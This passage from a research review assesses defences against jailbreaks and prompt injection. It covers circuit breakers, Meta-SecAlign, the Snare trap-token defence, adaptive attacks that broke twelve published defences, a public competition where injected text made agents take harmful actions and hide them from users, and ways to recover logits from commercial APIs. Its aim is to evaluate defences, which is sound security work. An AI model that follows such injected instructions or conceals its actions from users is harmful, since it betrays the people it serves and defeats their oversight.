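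Fort's experiments give a reason to expect this to help, because an attacker who sets vectors has far more control than one who chooses tokens. However, training has to limit the size of the changes to the vectors, since no model could resist unlimited ones, and a suffix might move the vectors beyond that limit. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) draw a similar lesson from image recognition, where training gave meaningful resistance only when developers optimised new attacks throughout it, and only against the types of attack they used.

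Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, train the model so that its internal vectors for harmful text move away from their original directions and those for ordinary text stay almost unchanged. A model that starts a harmful reply should then fail to continue it coherently, even if the attacker has forced it to begin by agreeing. The method adds no computation when the model answers.

Circuit breakers did not withstand adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write attack prompts and reached 100% success on a standard set of harmful requests. Thompson and Sklar also report that a model with circuit breakers was not robust to their methods in initial tests. This may be because the training covers only the internal states its examples produce, while an attacker can look for other ways to elicit the same content.

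Nasr and colleagues did not attack any defence that optimises changes to internal vectors during training, so their results don't settle how well that approach works.

### Separating instructions from data

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) defend against prompt injection by marking untrusted text with its own role in the chat template and training the model to ignore instructions in that text. They assume that the software can identify untrusted text and that an attacker can't insert the real role markers.

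Each training example contains a task, some data and an unrelated instruction planted in the data. Suppose the user wants a summary of an email that tells the model to write a poem. The preferred reply y_w is the summary, and the rejected reply y_l is the poem. Training minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under the original model, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. If training doubles the probability of the summary and halves that of the poem, the term in square brackets rises from 0 to 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

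An earlier version, SecAlign, always planted the instruction at the end of the data. Models trained this way learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent is often the user's real request, and some returned empty replies. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the start. It also uses the original model's own replies as training examples, so training doesn't push the model towards another model's style.

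The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B. AgentDojo tests agents that use software tools, WASP tests web navigation, and AlpacaFarm tests ordinary instructions.

| Measure | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful tasks completed, AgentDojo | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Useful tasks completed, WASP | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Fixed attacks, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
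| Fixed attacks, AlpacaFarm | 95.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GCG, AlpacaFarm | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's perfect score on AgentDojo is much less impressive because the model could do hardly any useful work there. Meta-SecAlign reduced usefulness by at most 2.7 percentage points across eight tests, and it adds no computation to each reply. The improvement on useful AgentDojo tasks is specific to this Llama model, which otherwise often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck repeating calls.

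The last two rows show how much the type of test matters. Attacks written in advance almost never worked, but GCG still succeeded nearly half the time. Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks by having a language model rewrite the injected text, and succeeded 96% of the time on AgentDojo. The best agent-written methods in *Claudini* succeeded on every test instruction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks still defeat their model.

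An attacker might not need a new search for every target. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) describes a version of GCG that attacks saved copies of a model from successive stages of its defensive training, using the suffix found for each copy to start the search on the next. One 25-token suffix for a Llama-3-8B model defended with SecAlign worked on 64.1% of prompts that the search had not used. Outsiders rarely have those saved copies, but anyone who obtains a suffix can use it.

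### Traps for the search

Snare, the defence that Du and colleagues propose, tries to mislead the attacker's search. They choose 100 "trap" tokens that rarely occur in ordinary text, then fine-tune the model with four aims:

- A suffix that contains a trap has a lower token-forcing loss than a similar suffix without one.
- The gradient rates a trap as the best replacement token, so GCG puts it on the shortlist.
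- The loss for suffixes with traps stays above a minimum, so they rarely succeed.
- The model tends to answer such suffixes with something harmless that isn't a refusal, which fools attackers who stop once refusal phrases disappear.

In the earlier *violin* example, a trap would look better than *bow* or *string*. Choosing it would lower the loss a little, but the search would then get stuck.

The defence uses about 16 megabytes of extra memory and does not delay the model's replies. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.7 percentage points for Llama-3-8B, 1.5 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 4.2 for Vicuna-13B.

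Du and colleagues report that the average success rate of five suffix attacks fell from 53% to 1%. The 1% excludes successful attacks whose prompts contain a trap, because an operator could trace them, so it is relevant only if the operator checks prompts for traps. When every harmful reply is counted, the average was 8.3%, and the rate for one attack, Transfer, was 30%.

#### The test with 4,000 steps

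Du and colleagues used GCG on Qwen-2.5-7B to test the defence against an attacker who knows all 100 traps and excludes them. The success rate was 0%, even after 4,000 steps, compared with 28% for an ordinary 500-step attack on the undefended model.

Du and colleagues' GCG checks 64 candidates per step. If they kept that setting for the longer search, its 4,000 steps checked 256,000 strings, the same number as one default run by Zou and colleagues. The average loss was still falling, from 1.19 after 1,000 steps to 0.95 after 4,000.

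#### Removed or hidden?

Some defences for image models made gradients useless but left the weakness in place, so attacks that didn't rely on those gradients still worked. Several results suggest that Snare does more than make gradients useless. Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search, which uses no gradients, succeeded on 77% to 94% of requests to the undefended models but only 5% with Snare, even counting traceable successes. Snare also reduced the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks from 38% to 4% and that of PAIR from 17% to 6%. DrAttack, which splits a request into parts and has the model reassemble it, dropped from 41% success to 8%, although it still succeeded on 21% of requests to Qwen.

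The Transfer attack is the best evidence that a weakness remains. It relaxes GCG's requirement for an exact opening, which Snare's training is designed around. All 91 of the attack's successful prompts contained traps, so the obvious next test is to run it with the traps excluded, but Du and colleagues didn't report doing this. Their adaptive tests used only GCG, on one model, and didn't include adaptive random search, reinforcement learning or human attackers.

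Snare seems to make some attacks harder, but the 0% result doesn't show that it removes the weakness. The harmless replies give weaker protection, since an attacker who reads them or uses a good judge won't mistake them for a successful attack.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They chose the attack that seemed most promising for each defence and checked the successes by hand.

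| Type of defence | Number | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | 95% or more |
| Training on attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | 4 | 71% for one, over 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks the attacker isn't meant to know | 2 | 95% for one, and every test case for the other |

The figures can't be used to rank the defences because they come from different benchmarks. Keeping a check secret offered limited protection. One of the hidden checks failed in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about it, and in 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

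Most of the successful attacks were readable text, and Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks too unreliable to be the main test of a defence. A defence that stops GCG may therefore have stopped only one of the weaker attacks. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Where they compared the participants with the automated search, the participants together broke every defence, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because it counts the best result from many people.

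#### Why fixed attack sets flatter defences

A fixed set contains prompts that worked on some earlier model. Changing the model can break those prompts without making it much harder to find new ones. In *Snare*, strings optimised on the undefended models never worked on the defended ones, yet the same attack run directly on the defended models produced harmful replies 30% of the time. (The first result counts only untraced successes, but strings from an undefended model have little reason to contain traps.)

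The *Purple Problem* paper has an even clearer example, in which the defence is just an instruction in Llama-2's system prompt. The instruction blocked 86.3% of suffixes optimised without it, but almost none after the researchers optimised the suffixes again with it in place.

Developers also often use known attacks to design or train a defence, then test it on similar attacks. In most machine learning, test examples resemble the inputs a system will receive in use, but attackers choose their inputs after seeing the defence, so they can look for attacks the training did not cover. Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence against attention hijacking has not been tested against such an attacker either.

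### Raising the attacker's cost

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on compute because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how little compute that would take. They argue that a defence doesn't provide real security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. At the rental price in the opening section, a day on eight H100s costs about $530, which is far more than the 40 cents estimated for a short GCG run but affordable for a determined attacker.

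Making an attack harder can still stop people who have little to gain. Nasr and colleagues see detectors as useful against unsophisticated attackers for this reason, even though they broke every detector they tested. The added difficulty matters most on a hosted service. If a defence reduces the success rate of each independent attempt from 50% to 1%, an attacker needs an average of 100 attempts to succeed instead of two, which gives the operator many more chances to notice the attack.

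Meta-SecAlign roughly halved GCG's success rate on the 70-billion-parameter model. If attempts on different prompts are independent, an attacker must then do about twice as much work for each successful attack.

Reusing attack strings weakens the argument further. Suppose a defence raises the cost of a search 100-fold, from 40 cents to $40. An attacker who needs a new string for every target pays $40 each time, but one who puts the same string in 10,000 emails pays 0.4 cents per email. Thompson and Sklar found single prompts that worked on at least 88% of new requests to each of three models. These prompts had an average perplexity of 118, which is low enough to pass many perplexity filters.

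Operators can block a string once they recognise it, so heavy reuse makes a string more likely to be blocked. But suffix generators such as SALSA can produce many variants with little extra compute, and blocking one exact string doesn't stop the others. Erase-and-check avoids this problem for short suffixes because its guarantee covers all of them, however much compute the attacker uses, but the operator has to run extra checks on every prompt.

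## Observations of deployed systems

Attackers on a publicly available service choose the attack, the target and the budget, whereas researchers make these choices in a laboratory test. The service's provider decides how much of the model's output attackers can see.

### A public competition

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents through text the agents would read while doing ordinary jobs, such as a marketing email in an inbox. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people, competing for a share of $40,000, made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in three weeks, and that 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

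To succeed, the text usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and then conceal that action from the user in its reply. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an urgent email about a contract as read and leave the email out of its summary. In most of the 41 scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the reply.

Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. However, at least one attack worked on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The difference between counting by attempt and counting by scenario may help explain why *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on an earlier competition, reports success rates near 100%.

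Success on Opus 4.5 depended heavily on the scenario. Twenty-four scenarios had no successful attack, but only about seven would have had none if every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their attempts evenly. Anthropic's own tests of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, show a similar pattern. According to VentureBeat, attacks on an agent that operates a graphical interface, without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. With safeguards, attacks succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

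In the competition, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that call software tools, 3.1% on agents that operate a screen and 2.5% on coding agents. The organisers built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real work and simulated much of the rest, so the simpler scenarios may overstate the risk.

These figures describe models from 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had run the competition five more times by August 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark. This ranks Mythos 5.1 against Anthropic's earlier models but doesn't show how often attacks still succeed.

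### Transfer between open and closed models

Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and tried them on every model. Overall, 53% worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The rates also depended on where the attack had first succeeded.

| Model on which the attack first succeeded | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
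|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% when repeated | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | just over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

The target is the same throughout the first column of results, so a weak target can't explain the differences. Changing the source model seems to matter a great deal here, but it hardly mattered in Biswas and colleagues' tests. However, those tests used GCG suffixes, while these attacks are mostly readable text.

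Dziemian and colleagues conclude that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. But the 44 attacks from Opus 4.5 come from the minority of scenarios in which that model ever failed, and those scenarios may be easy to attack on every model. A fairer comparison would use attacks from different sources on the same scenarios. Participants could also refine an attack on weaker models before trying it on Opus 4.5, which would favour attacks that already worked widely.

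The 95 attacks on a Qwen model that Hofer and colleagues cite come from this competition. The organisers chose these attacks because they had failed on closed models, which made them safer to publish. They therefore can't show how often attacks on open models transfer to closed ones.

One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In each attack, the participant told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel.

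### Strengths and distortions of a competition

Red-teaming competitions can reveal attacks that the designers of a controlled experiment did not think of, because hundreds of people try different ideas and change them after seeing the results. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that this makes competitions useful when models already resist known attacks. Such competitions are a form of the adaptive testing that Nasr and colleagues recommend.

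The drawback is that participants decide where to put their effort. The 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results depend heavily on a few people's skills and habits. The organisers limited one source of bias by hiding the models' names and randomising their order. Most models had between 130 and 160 participants, and success rates showed no clear relationship with the number of participants.

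Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition. In a Gray Swan article, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026), Dziemian presents this as evidence that more effort always produced more successful attacks. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so someone who changed one word in a working attack could score again. Part of the steady growth may come from this reuse. The article also promotes Gray Swan's security products, so the company has a commercial interest in the finding.

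Prizes can encourage such reuse. At a related competition in 2025, Gray Swan rewarded people for large numbers of successes and for being the first to break a model in a given scenario. It also offered fast-tracked job interviews to the ten people with the most successes. Participants therefore had a reason to try a good template everywhere, unlike a criminal who needs it to work only once.

The success rates reported by Dziemian and colleagues are not a true upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, although they describe them as one. The rates average over everyone's experiments, including those of beginners, and an expert with an automated search could do better. The attackers did have unusual advantages, since they saw the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers had also asked providers to switch off their filters.

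Microsoft (2025) ran a competition in which attackers couldn't see the model's replies. Defences that included text classifiers and checks on the model's internal states protected it. Some attacks still succeeded, so attackers don't need to see the replies.

### What commercial interfaces expose

Hayase and colleagues' search relied on two features of OpenAI's interface. The returned probabilities showed whether a change to the prompt had helped, and token bias brought unlikely tokens into the returned list. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) explains how to combine them to recover the logits for the entire vocabulary. Suppose an attacker adds 100 to the logits of both *mat* and *violin* in the opening section's example, and the service returns log-probabilities of −0.13 and −2.13. Both tokens received the same bias and softmax divides both by the same total, so the difference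 of 2 is the original gap between their logits. If the service returns five tokens per query and the attacker uses one as a reference, each query reveals the logits of the other four relative to it. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would take about 12,600 queries.

An attacker with enough complete sets of logits can work out the dimension of the model's final internal vector and, up to a change of coordinates, the matrix that turns it into logits. This exposes only the last step of the model, so the attacker still can't compute gradients through the rest.

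#### Restrictions on probabilities and token bias

Since its 2024 change to token bias, OpenAI has also stopped providing token probabilities for some models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't support log-probabilities or custom sampling temperatures. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must not request log-probabilities when a GPT-6 model reasons before answering. Developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in three other GPT-6 models, which may therefore still return probabilities.

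Microsoft's documentation from July 2025 lists log-probabilities and token bias as unsupported on reasoning models. OpenAI still offered token bias on some models in December 2026, with values from −100 to 100.

Logit bias can reveal information even when the system doesn't return probabilities. Under greedy decoding, an attacker could raise the bias on *violin* until the model output it instead of *mat*. The switch would happen just above 2, the gap between their logits. If the gap were known to lie between 0 and 100, the attacker could find it to within 0.1 in ten queries by halving the range of possible values each time.

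A service's behavior can also differ from its documentation. Users in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the probability of the chosen token, but three returned server errors when users asked for two or more alternatives. The errors could have come from a fault rather than a deliberate restriction.

OpenAI's documents give no reason for removing probabilities from GPT-6 Astra, and security may not be the only one. If a model writes reasoning r before its answer, the probability of a target t given a prompt x is

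p(t | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) p(t | x, r)

A service that returned the answer's log-probabilities would normally give them only for the reasoning the model happened to write. Suppose the target answer has a probability of 0.9 after one line of reasoning and 0.01 after another. The service could return either value for the same prompt, which would make small improvements hard for an attacker to detect.

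#### Searches that use only replies

An attacker who sees only text can estimate probabilities from repeated replies. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, lists a maximum of 128 replies per request, although support for individual settings varies by model. Detecting the rise from 9% to 12% in the earlier *violin* example took about 1,600 replies to each prompt, which would require 13 requests per prompt at that limit. The attacker would still pay for every reply. The same page describes an identifier for each end user, which can help OpenAI detect people who break its rules.

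An attacker who optimises a string on a hosted model may have to start again when the provider replaces the model. OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo and all versions of GPT-4 Turbo to shut down by late October 2026, and GPT-5 in December. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep attacking the same version indefinitely.

### Evidence of optimised strings in real attacks

None of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the competition is an optimised token string. The closest is encoded or invisible text, though the hidden text is still a readable instruction. This strategy appeared in about 25,000 attempts, 3.4% of which succeeded.

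The competition is poor evidence of how useful optimised strings would be. Gray Swan's general rules, as of June 2025, ban automated tools for writing or submitting attacks, which would have excluded GCG if they applied to the competition. Another Gray Swan challenge allows AI tools for writing attacks but not scripts for sending them, so a participant could prepare a string on a surrogate model and paste it in by hand, but couldn't send thousands of queries automatically.

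The list of strategies could also have missed a few optimised strings. A language model labelled the submissions, and the researchers then reduced nearly 1,000 groups of labels to 27, so rare strings of gibberish could easily have ended up in a broader category.

Prompt injection is well documented in commercial products. Dziemian and colleagues cite demonstrations against Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin. In 2025 Microsoft issued a public vulnerability record, CVE-2025-32711, for a prompt injection attack by email. Demonstrations and vulnerability records show that a product had a weakness, but not that criminals exploited it.

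Researchers have also used optimisation to attack closed models. Dziemian and colleagues cite a paper in which researchers did this through a fine-tuning interface, which lets customers train a company's model on their own examples. Such services often report the loss on those examples, and an attacker may be able to use it to guide a search, much as they would use the token-forcing loss, even if the chat interface returns only text.

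None of these examples involves a criminal using an optimised string against a deployed product. A lack of public reports would be only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because each one is unlikely to be identified. If criminals had carried out 20 such attacks, and each had a 2% chance of leading to a public report that recognised the string as optimised, there would be a 67% chance of no such report.

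Several things could keep that chance low. Victims may not notice an attack if the agent hides what it did. Investigators need the exact input, which the operator may not have kept. Even with the input, they may not recognise the method, because Thompson and Sklar's fluent strings resemble ordinary text and the attacks in *Claudini* mix readable instructions with gibberish. Companies also have good reason to keep working attacks private, as the competition's organisers did with most of theirs.

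Criminals may also have little use for optimised strings, because readable instructions need no specialist software and worked on every model in the competition. In Hofer and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, readable injections written by a language model succeeded about twice as often as injections produced by GCG. A lack of reports could therefore mean that attacks with optimised strings are rare, that nobody recognises them, or both.

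Providers could gather better evidence by recording suspicious inputs and checking whether they still work after small changes in wording. A readable instruction usually should, while an optimised suffix often fails after a few changes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week bug bounty against agents in commercial use, which could also provide evidence about optimised strings, but only if its rules allow participants to submit them.
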